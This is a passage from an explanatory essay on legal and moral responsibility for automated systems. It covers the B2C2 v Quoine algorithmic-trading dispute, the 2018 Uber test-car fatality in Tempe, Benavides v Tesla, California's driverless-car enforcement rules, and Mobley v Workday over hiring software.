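Early the next morning, B2C2's co-founder Maxime Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Lozada, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, cancelled the trades and reversed the payments. By then B2C2's program had used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin.

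### The choices on each side

Boonen had written almost all of B2C2's software, which was itself a chained pipeline. It ran 12 pricing strategies in sequence, each taking the previous one's price as its input. The first strategy calculated its price from the 20 best orders in the exchange's book, ignoring very small ones. If the book was empty, it would have no price to pass on, and the later strategies would fail. Boonen could have made the program stop when this happened, but he wanted it to run day and night with little supervision, so he gave it a fallback price.

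The fallback price for selling ether was at first close to infinity, then 50 bitcoin, and from June 2016 it was 10. Quoine's expert witness, Vikram Kapoor, thought B2C2 had lowered it to get such orders filled, because the exchange was more likely to reject a higher price. Boonen agreed that he had wanted the exchange to accept the orders. He also said that a single figure no longer suited all the currencies B2C2 traded, and that 50 was too far from the market price to protect B2C2 against bugs or sudden price changes. He wanted a price good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

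The program had a limit on the size of its sell orders, but this protected only B2C2. The limit counted each ether as $50 whatever price B2C2 was asking, so an ether sold for 10 bitcoin, or $12,000, still counted as $50. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, observed that a limit on the bitcoin B2C2 received would have protected the buyers at B2C2's expense.

Thorley also listed seven things Quoine had failed to do. The table combines them with the decisions on B2C2's side.

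| Decision or omission | Who | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing passwords without updating the Quoter Program | Quoine | The main market maker stopped placing orders |
| No working error message | Quoine | Nobody found the fault for six days |
| No halt when the order book was empty | Quoine | Trading went on with almost no sellers |
| No rejection of abnormal prices | Quoine | The exchange accepted offers at 10 bitcoin |
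| No price range for forced purchases | Quoine | The software bought at any price |
| No check that customers could pay | Quoine | Pulsar spent bitcoin it didn't have |
| No contract term for reversing abnormal trades | Quoine | Quoine had no clear right to cancel |
| A fallback price instead of a stop | Boonen | The program went on selling without market data |
| No limit on the bitcoin a sale could bring in | Boonen | Nothing in the program flagged the windfall |
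| Watching trades only from 8 am to 6 pm GMT | B2C2's founders | Nobody was watching at 11.52 pm |

People on both sides were causally responsible. Either a price range for forced purchases or a program that stopped when it ran out of prices would have prevented the trades at 10 bitcoin. A check on customers' balances would have limited Pulsar's spending to its 13.5 bitcoin. Lozada conceded in court that the missing balance check was poor design. He would not quite call it a bug, because the programmers had built what the designers specified and the designers had not thought of this case.

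### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine's contract with its users stated that a filled order was "irreversible". A month before the trades, Quoine posted a risk statement on its website that mentioned cancelling transactions at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this had not become part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was unilateral mistake, the rule that a person can't enforce a contract after knowingly taking advantage of the other side's error.

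An earlier Singapore case shows how the rule works between people. An employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a $3,854 printer to $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers before the shop noticed. Some of the buyers sued to get their printers. They lost because they had known the price was a mistake.

Singapore law has two versions of the rule. At common law, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. In equity, a body of law that developed to soften the common law, a court can set the contract aside if the other side only ought to have known, provided it also behaved unconscionably.

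Neither version fits trades that no human knew about. The legal scholars Low and Mik, whom the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted, pointed out that someone who doesn't know a contract exists can't know that the other party is mistaken about it. If the law stopped there, anyone who traded through a program would be immune from the rule.

Quoine suggested asking what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor that night. Thorley thought this artificial, because they had chosen to trade without meeting. He compared the programs to a kitchen blender, which each time serves the purpose of the cook who fills it and switches it on. But the person who switches on a trading program doesn't determine how it trades, so the Singapore International Commercial Court looked to what the programmer knew when writing the relevant code.

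The law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that four of the five appeal judges agreed to look to the programmer's knowledge, but included anything the programmer learned up to the moment of the contract. They also included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise a trader could write a program innocently, discover later that it was profiting from other people's errors, and leave it running.

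Under the majority's test, a court considers whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of that mistake. Low and Mik had objected that no programmer can foresee a particular future mistake. The judges replied that knowing the type of mistake is enough.

Boonen passed the test because, although he knew the order book might empty and the program would then quote a price of 10 bitcoin, he thought a sale at that price unlikely. He also knew that someone's error might cause such a sale, but he didn't think it was the only possible cause. Thorley called the choice of price opportunistic but not sinister, and the appeal judges accepted this. They said Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the buyers' mistake in advance.

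The word "ever" makes the first part of this test very hard to meet. A programmer might expect nine out of ten sales at the fallback price to come from errors, and still not believe that all of them would. Elsewhere in the judgment, the majority say more loosely that it is enough if the programmer contemplated that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. On that wording, Boonen's purpose matters more than what he predicted. He avoided liability mainly because the judges believed he had set the price to keep his program running and protect B2C2.

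The majority did not strictly need to discuss Boonen's knowledge to reject the common-law argument. They held that Pulsar and Tomita were not mistaken about a term of the contract, because both programs had arrived at the price as designed. The customers' mistake was to believe that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared this to Quoine telling its own customers something false, without B2C2's involvement.

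Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract for cancelling the trades, and the courts left the amount of damages to a separate hearing. The appeal judges overturned Thorley's further finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. To reach these conclusions, the courts did not need to decide which company had contributed more to the events of that night.

### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, so he relied on equity. He thought a court should ask what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades and the state of the market. To him, the only possible answer was that a major error had occurred. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

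Lord Mance gave great weight to Boonen's email about a database breakdown, which Thorley had left out of his judgment. Boonen had testified that when he first saw the trades he suspected an error at the exchange or in his own program, checked both, and then thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Lord Mance doubted that this last belief could have lasted more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. The majority thought the email came too late to be relevant. If anything, they thought it helped Boonen, because a man who had planned to profit from a breakdown would hardly have reported one so urgently.

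Both readings of the email can be correct, because the judges were using it to answer different questions. It is good evidence both that Boonen had not set a trap and that he recognised a mistake as soon as he saw it. Lord Mance's approach doesn't require anyone at B2C2 to have done wrong before the trades. Under it, B2C2 would have to return the bitcoin because keeping it after discovering the error would be unconscionable.

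The majority objected that the parties had chosen a way of trading in which neither could check the terms before a trade, and had not bargained for a right to review them afterwards. Lord Mance answered that people could also write contract terms to deal with misrepresentation or duress, yet the law protects those who don't. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness was decisive, because the same trades could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program.

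Lord Mance's approach is most convincing for trades at 250 times the market price. If a trade were at twice the market price in a thin, volatile market, reasonable traders might disagree about whether there had been an error, and the losing side would have a strong incentive to allege one. Lord Mance limited this risk by requiring a fundamental error that was easy to reverse without harming the other side or third parties. Even so, traders would sometimes have to wait for a court to decide whether a completed trade was final. The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, but it lets a firm keep a windfall that its own director recognised as the result of a breakdown.

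### If a learned model had set the price

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic. The court explained that such a program always produces the same output from the same input, and that this one could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. A court could therefore trace the price of 10 bitcoin to the person who had put it in the program.

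The judges equated a program being deterministic with its programmer knowing what it would do, but machine learning can separate the two. Suppose B2C2 had used a neural network, trained on records of past trades to make as much profit as possible. The records include a few nights when an exchange made forced purchases from an almost empty order book, and very high offers earned large profits. The trained network then offers to sell at 10 bitcoin whenever the book is almost empty. If its training has finished and it doesn't choose at random, it will always give the same price for the same data, so it is deterministic by the court's definition, although nobody chose the price of 10. Conversely, a hand-written program that picks a random price between 9 and 11 isn't deterministic, but its author knows the range it will charge.

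The test was workable because a person had chosen the price and could explain the choice in court. When a learned model sets the price, tracing it back leads to the training data, the profit target and the decision to put the model into use. People made those decisions too, as in Bryson's argument from design, but they may never have thought about an offer of 10 bitcoin.

The test could still apply to some of these people. If the network's developers had seen in testing that its best profits came from other traders' breakdowns, and had released it to make more of those profits, they would have known the type of mistake and acted to exploit it. The longer period that the appeal judges adopted could also cover a firm that leaves the model running after the first windfall, because the firm can hardly say that it doesn't know what the model does.

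Responsibility is difficult to assign when a firm never checked its model for problems. Singapore law treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, but only if there was some real reason to suspect a mistake. A firm that ought to have known but honestly didn't might avoid responsibility, because relief in equity also requires unconscionable conduct. That firm would be better off than a competitor that tested its model carefully and found the problem.

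Knowledge could also be divided between companies. Boonen was both B2C2's programmer and one of its directors, so the judges readily attributed his knowledge to B2C2. If a supplier had trained the model and B2C2 had only switched it on, the supplier might know about the breakdowns while B2C2 did not. The majority's reference to "the person running the algorithm" would make B2C2's own knowledge relevant, but it doesn't settle whether the supplier's knowledge should count against B2C2.

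Thorley had deliberately left open how to treat learned systems, saying that the law would develop, particularly where a computer could be said to "have a mind of its own". The majority likewise confined its rule to deterministic programs. Lord Mance's test would apply to a learned model with little change, because a court would compare the trade with the market and would not need to find anyone who had chosen the price.

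### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took up automated contracts soon after the Singapore appeal. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote that December, recommended the model law to all states. The model law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did.

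Article 7 determines whose action it is when a system makes or accepts an offer. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about the individual action. Under this rule, B2C2's offers would clearly be attributed to B2C2, even if a neural network had set the price.

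However, attribution doesn't determine who wins. The guide describes it as a preliminary step, separate from liability. The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind, under which a person's intentions could be inferred from a system's design and the circumstances of its use. They left the matter to judges instead, because national laws and situations vary so much. A country that enacts Article 7 therefore still has to choose between something like the Singapore majority's test and something like Lord Mance's.

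Article 8, which is optional, comes closer to addressing the problem. When a system takes an action its user could not reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on that action if they knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. The article is aimed mainly at non-deterministic AI systems but also covers deterministic ones. The relevant knowledge is that of the other party to the contract, not a programmer's, and the mistake doesn't have to concern a contract term.

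Article 8 might have helped Pulsar if it had applied to the trades of April 2017. Pulsar had accepted that the exchange could buy ether on its behalf without asking, but it could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. The harder question is when B2C2 had to know this, because the article does not specify a time. At 11.52 pm nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades, but by early the next morning Boonen was writing about a breakdown. The parties can also override Article 8 by agreement, so B2C2 could have pointed to the term in Quoine's contract that made filled orders irreversible.

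## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system failed. She was looking down towards her phone. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not Uber, although federal investigators found failings by both.

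### From first detection to impact

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with a chained pipeline. Its sensors included eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go and planned the car's speed and steering to avoid it. The last link was Vasquez, who was instructed to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

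The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data. The table summarizes the sequence as recorded in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
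| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
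| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; no room left to steer around it; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Vasquez takes the wheel |

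Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car's system reported no sensor failures. It had detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash, but every prediction before the last 1.5 seconds put her outside the car's path.

### Why the predictions were wrong

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. An object newly classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

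Herzberg was walking beside a bicycle, and the software switched its classification of her among three classes, none of which was "pedestrian". She moved roughly 30 feet from left to right in those 5.6 seconds. A record of her positions would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding it.

The lost history can't be the whole explanation, though. The software kept classifying her as a bicycle from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had a full second of her positions, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Its assumption that bicycles follow lanes seems to have outweighed the sensor data.

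Even if the software had correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted the crossing. The designers had programmed it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a marked crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Its trainers used motorised dummies to teach drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had trained its drivers for a hazard it had left out of the software's goals, so it was relying on the drivers to deal with it.

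After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere on the road, and to keep an object's history when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The engineers had spent months studying this crash, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unexpected situations. But it does suggest that the sensors had collected enough data for the car to have braked in time.

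### The braking rules

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber wanted to prevent violent stops for false alarms and expected the driver to act if the danger was real, but the software did not alert the driver when that second began.

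After that second, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little, even though the delay is an obvious thing to blame for the death. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because under those limits the braking force could build up only slowly.

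Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. The software could no longer avoid the collision largely because of limits that engineers had chosen.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

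Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulations, which assumed perfect sensors. However, Britain's Thatcham Research tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In the simulations, the factory system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from how each system's designers allowed it to use the brakes.

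When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it now left the factory braking on. Its engineers had changed their radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands took priority.

### One driver, rarely checked

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave drivers a tablet that simplified the recording and moved to one person per car, which let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the remaining driver had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. The driver also no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard, or whose presence would be a reminder to pay attention.

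Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

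Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at every driver. Managers seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had ever reviewed Vasquez's. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Having caught that many with so few checks, Uber could foresee that more drivers would break the policy, so by Thompson's standard for executives it has no excuse for failing to predict Vasquez's lapse.

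Research on automation gave Uber another reason to expect its drivers to be inattentive. People get worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. As Uber's software improved, its drivers would have become less reliable as a backup. Yet the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also filled that role.

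Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without an application or a safety plan, as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary.

### The Board's findings and the prosecution

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it blamed on the company's poor safety culture. It also cited the state's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as further factors.

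The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez's inattention was therefore a cause, but that doesn't explain why it should rank above Uber's decisions. If Volvo's simulations are right, leaving the factory braking on would probably have saved Herzberg too, even with Vasquez looking at her phone. The Board says its ranking does not assign fault or blame, though it can easily be mistaken for a verdict. Federal law keeps the Board's reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages.

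In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, the Arizona county attorney handling the case said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its driver. Uber later sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

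The many hands problem helps to explain this outcome. The people who chose the braking limits, removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched each contributed to the crash, probably without expecting anyone to die. Vasquez, by contrast, was one identifiable person, caught on camera breaking a rule she had been taught.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used it as a metaphor for what happens to people who work with automated systems, drawing on several well-known accidents and their media coverage. By her definition, a moral crumple zone arises when people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over how an automated or autonomous system behaved. This protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the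 nearest human operator".

John Naughton's Observer column, republished as Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, puts the Uber driver, Vasquez, in the same position as the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots in an Air France accident. The comparison is only partly right. Vasquez had no say over the classification software, the braking rules or the staffing, and the software gave its only warning 0.2 seconds before impact. But she could have stopped the car at any time by pressing the brake, and she could have put her phone away. A driver who had watched the road and still reacted too late would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

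The NTSB called Vasquez's 26.5-second glance "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and the two are hard to separate. Vasquez may deserve blame for starting a television show at work, and Uber may also deserve blame for having her work alone and almost unsupervised at a task that people are known to do badly. The misattribution in Tempe was therefore mainly that nobody besides Vasquez was blamed, at least in the criminal courts.

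### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Prosecutors have their own reasons for choosing a defendant, so the Tempe case can't show whether people in general blame the human more readily than the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* by asking people to judge hypothetical crashes. In each crash, a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. Each driver was either a human or a machine, and the secondary driver could override the primary one.

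When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less and held it less responsible for the death. The Uber crash fits the second case, with the software as the primary driver and Vasquez as the secondary one.

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faulty AI in semi-autonomous cars. If jurors share this tendency, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers to make such cars safe, and national safety rules may be needed instead. It is uncertain whether jurors would react as the experiment's participants did, because participants judged a short description of a crash, while jurors hear weeks of testimony about what a company knew and could have done differently.

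### Benavides v Tesla

A Miami jury judged a real crash of this kind in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

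The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation for its share, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which only Tesla owed.

The jury assigned most of the responsibility to the human, which is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding. It doesn't confirm the finding, because nobody knows what share the jury would have given a human co-driver who made the same mistake as Autopilot. The $243 million total was also not a weak reaction. Punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, so a company with a third of the responsibility can still face a very large penalty.

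Tesla's supporters object to this. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Only the second point bears directly on punitive damages, because someone who contributes less to a crash can still have behaved worse, for example by leaving a known danger in place for years.

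The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that such large awards discourage useful innovation. They want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

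The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in the summer of 2026.

Uber had far more control over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee. It hired her, trained her, set her hours and filmed her at work, while McGee was a customer driving his own car. Yet the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, and no court decided how much of the Tempe crash was Uber's fault. Much of the difference comes from the kind of proceeding. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, but a criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty, and Uber was never a defendant.

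### Traffic violations with nobody at the wheel

Many cars on American roads now have no safety driver. In California, such cars had broken traffic rules and "gotten away with it", according to a Los Angeles Times report in the Miami Herald (2026). That changed on 1 July 2026, when a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, gave police the power to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

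A notice is weaker than a traffic ticket because it doesn't carry a fine, according to the car site Wheelfront. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will investigate each notice and decide what, if anything, the company has to fix, according to a DMV statement that The Washington Times (2026) quoted from another news outlet. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists narrower measures, such as limits on fleet size or on where, how fast and in what weather the company's cars may drive.

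Under these rules, the company is accountable for the violation even if no one has identified the engineer or line of code behind it. The nearest employee cannot be cited.

Driverless cars still rely on people, and the regulations set training, permit and licensing requirements for remote drivers and assistants. If one of them misses a warning, investigators will need to ask how many cars he or she was watching and who was supervising that person, as they did in Tempe.

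The regulations also require companies to test with a safety driver before they test without one. A light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles at each stage, and the manufacturer must prepare a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Arizona required nothing comparable when Uber was testing in Tempe.

On 17 November 2026, the DMV used its powers to ban Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Associated Press). The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had been using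 them in five of its 13 operating areas, including metropolitan Phoenix, which contains Tempe.

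## Job applicants screened by several companies' software: Mobley v Workday

A rejected job applicant may not know whose software processed the application, or whether any software evaluated it, whereas police in California know which company to notify when a Waymo taxi breaks a traffic rule. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. So far, the judges have ruled on whether applicants can sue a software vendor, who may join the case, and what evidence Workday has to hand over.

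### A rejection at 1.50 am

Mobley usually found a vacancy on a site such as LinkedIn, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). A link took him to Workday's platform on the employer's website, where he created an account and uploaded his résumé. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. A reader could infer his race and approximate age from the résumé, which listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He says he applied to Unum at 12.55 am and received a rejection at 1.50 am.

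Workday has described how one of its AI features, Candidate Skills Match, scores an application. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes the description:

1. The employer writes a job posting and chooses whether to turn the feature on.
2. The feature extracts skills from the posting and from the applicant's résumé.
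3. It compares the two sets of skills and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the score is pending or it can't produce one.

Mobley alleges that Workday's software can reject applicants by itself, and cites the company's website, which promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (Recruiters "disposition" an application when they give it an outcome, such as a rejection.) But Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control.

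A rejection email sent at 1.50 am suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show which rule rejected it. If Unum had set the platform to reject anyone without two years' call-centre experience, the platform could have sent the same email at the same hour without any AI score. Mobley's complaint would then be about Unum's rule rather than Workday's model.

The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But one person's applications aren't independent,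 because they share a résumé. Someone with a 2% chance each time would get no offers from 100 applications about 13% of the time, and strong competition or bias could make the chance that low.

### Employers, vendors and their suppliers

Nobody in the Workday case can explain a rejection as fully as Boonen could explain his 10 bitcoin price to the Singapore court. An employer sets the job's requirements, turns features on and decides what to do with a "low" match. The vendor designs the model, decides what counts as a good match and sets the product's defaults.

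Other companies made some of the decisions too. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024 and with it two more features: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

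The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. If the plaintiffs are right, recruiters who left years ago unknowingly helped shape the system, because the people they hired became its examples of good candidates.

A vendor may also start from someone else's model. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that many résumé screeners use variants of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

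### The vendor as the employer's agent

US federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and employment agencies, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that these laws didn't cover it because it only sold software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. At that stage of the case, a judge has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, so Lin decided only that Mobley had described such a delegation.

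Lin treated delegated work the same whether a person or a program did it. She cited an earlier case about an outside administrator that calculated pensions from mortality tables favouring men. The administrator was liable as the employer's agent. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, while the employers using the tool don't know. Workday's counsel accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the rejections. If the law didn't cover vendors, it seemed that nobody would be liable. This responsibility gap differs from the kind Matthias described, because the vendor understands its machine. The gap exists because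 the vendor has the knowledge but the employers have the legal duty, and Lin closed it by extending the duty to the vendor.

Not every software supplier is an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do more than apply the employer's criteria mechanically.

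Many real products fall between the two. For example, an employer could tell the platform to reject everyone Workday's model labels a "low" match. Lin's 2025 order suggests that this could be enough to make Workday an agent, because taking part in a decision includes more than rejecting someone automatically.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that the company finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because even if Workday knew that its tools had a discriminatory effect, that would not prove it intended the effect. She allowed Mobley to revive those claims if he later finds evidence of intent.

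The remaining claim was disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. A plaintiff has to identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove what Workday's programmers knew, whereas what Boonen knew was the central question about him in the Singapore case. Workday could therefore be liable even if no one there deserves blame.

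### The collective action and the fight over who belongs to it

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, which let other applicants join Mobley's case. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if three things are true:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
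- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Applicants don't qualify if the software filtered them using only the employer's own criteria. Lin left the two sides to agree on what counts as a recommendation, such as whether a "fair" match does.

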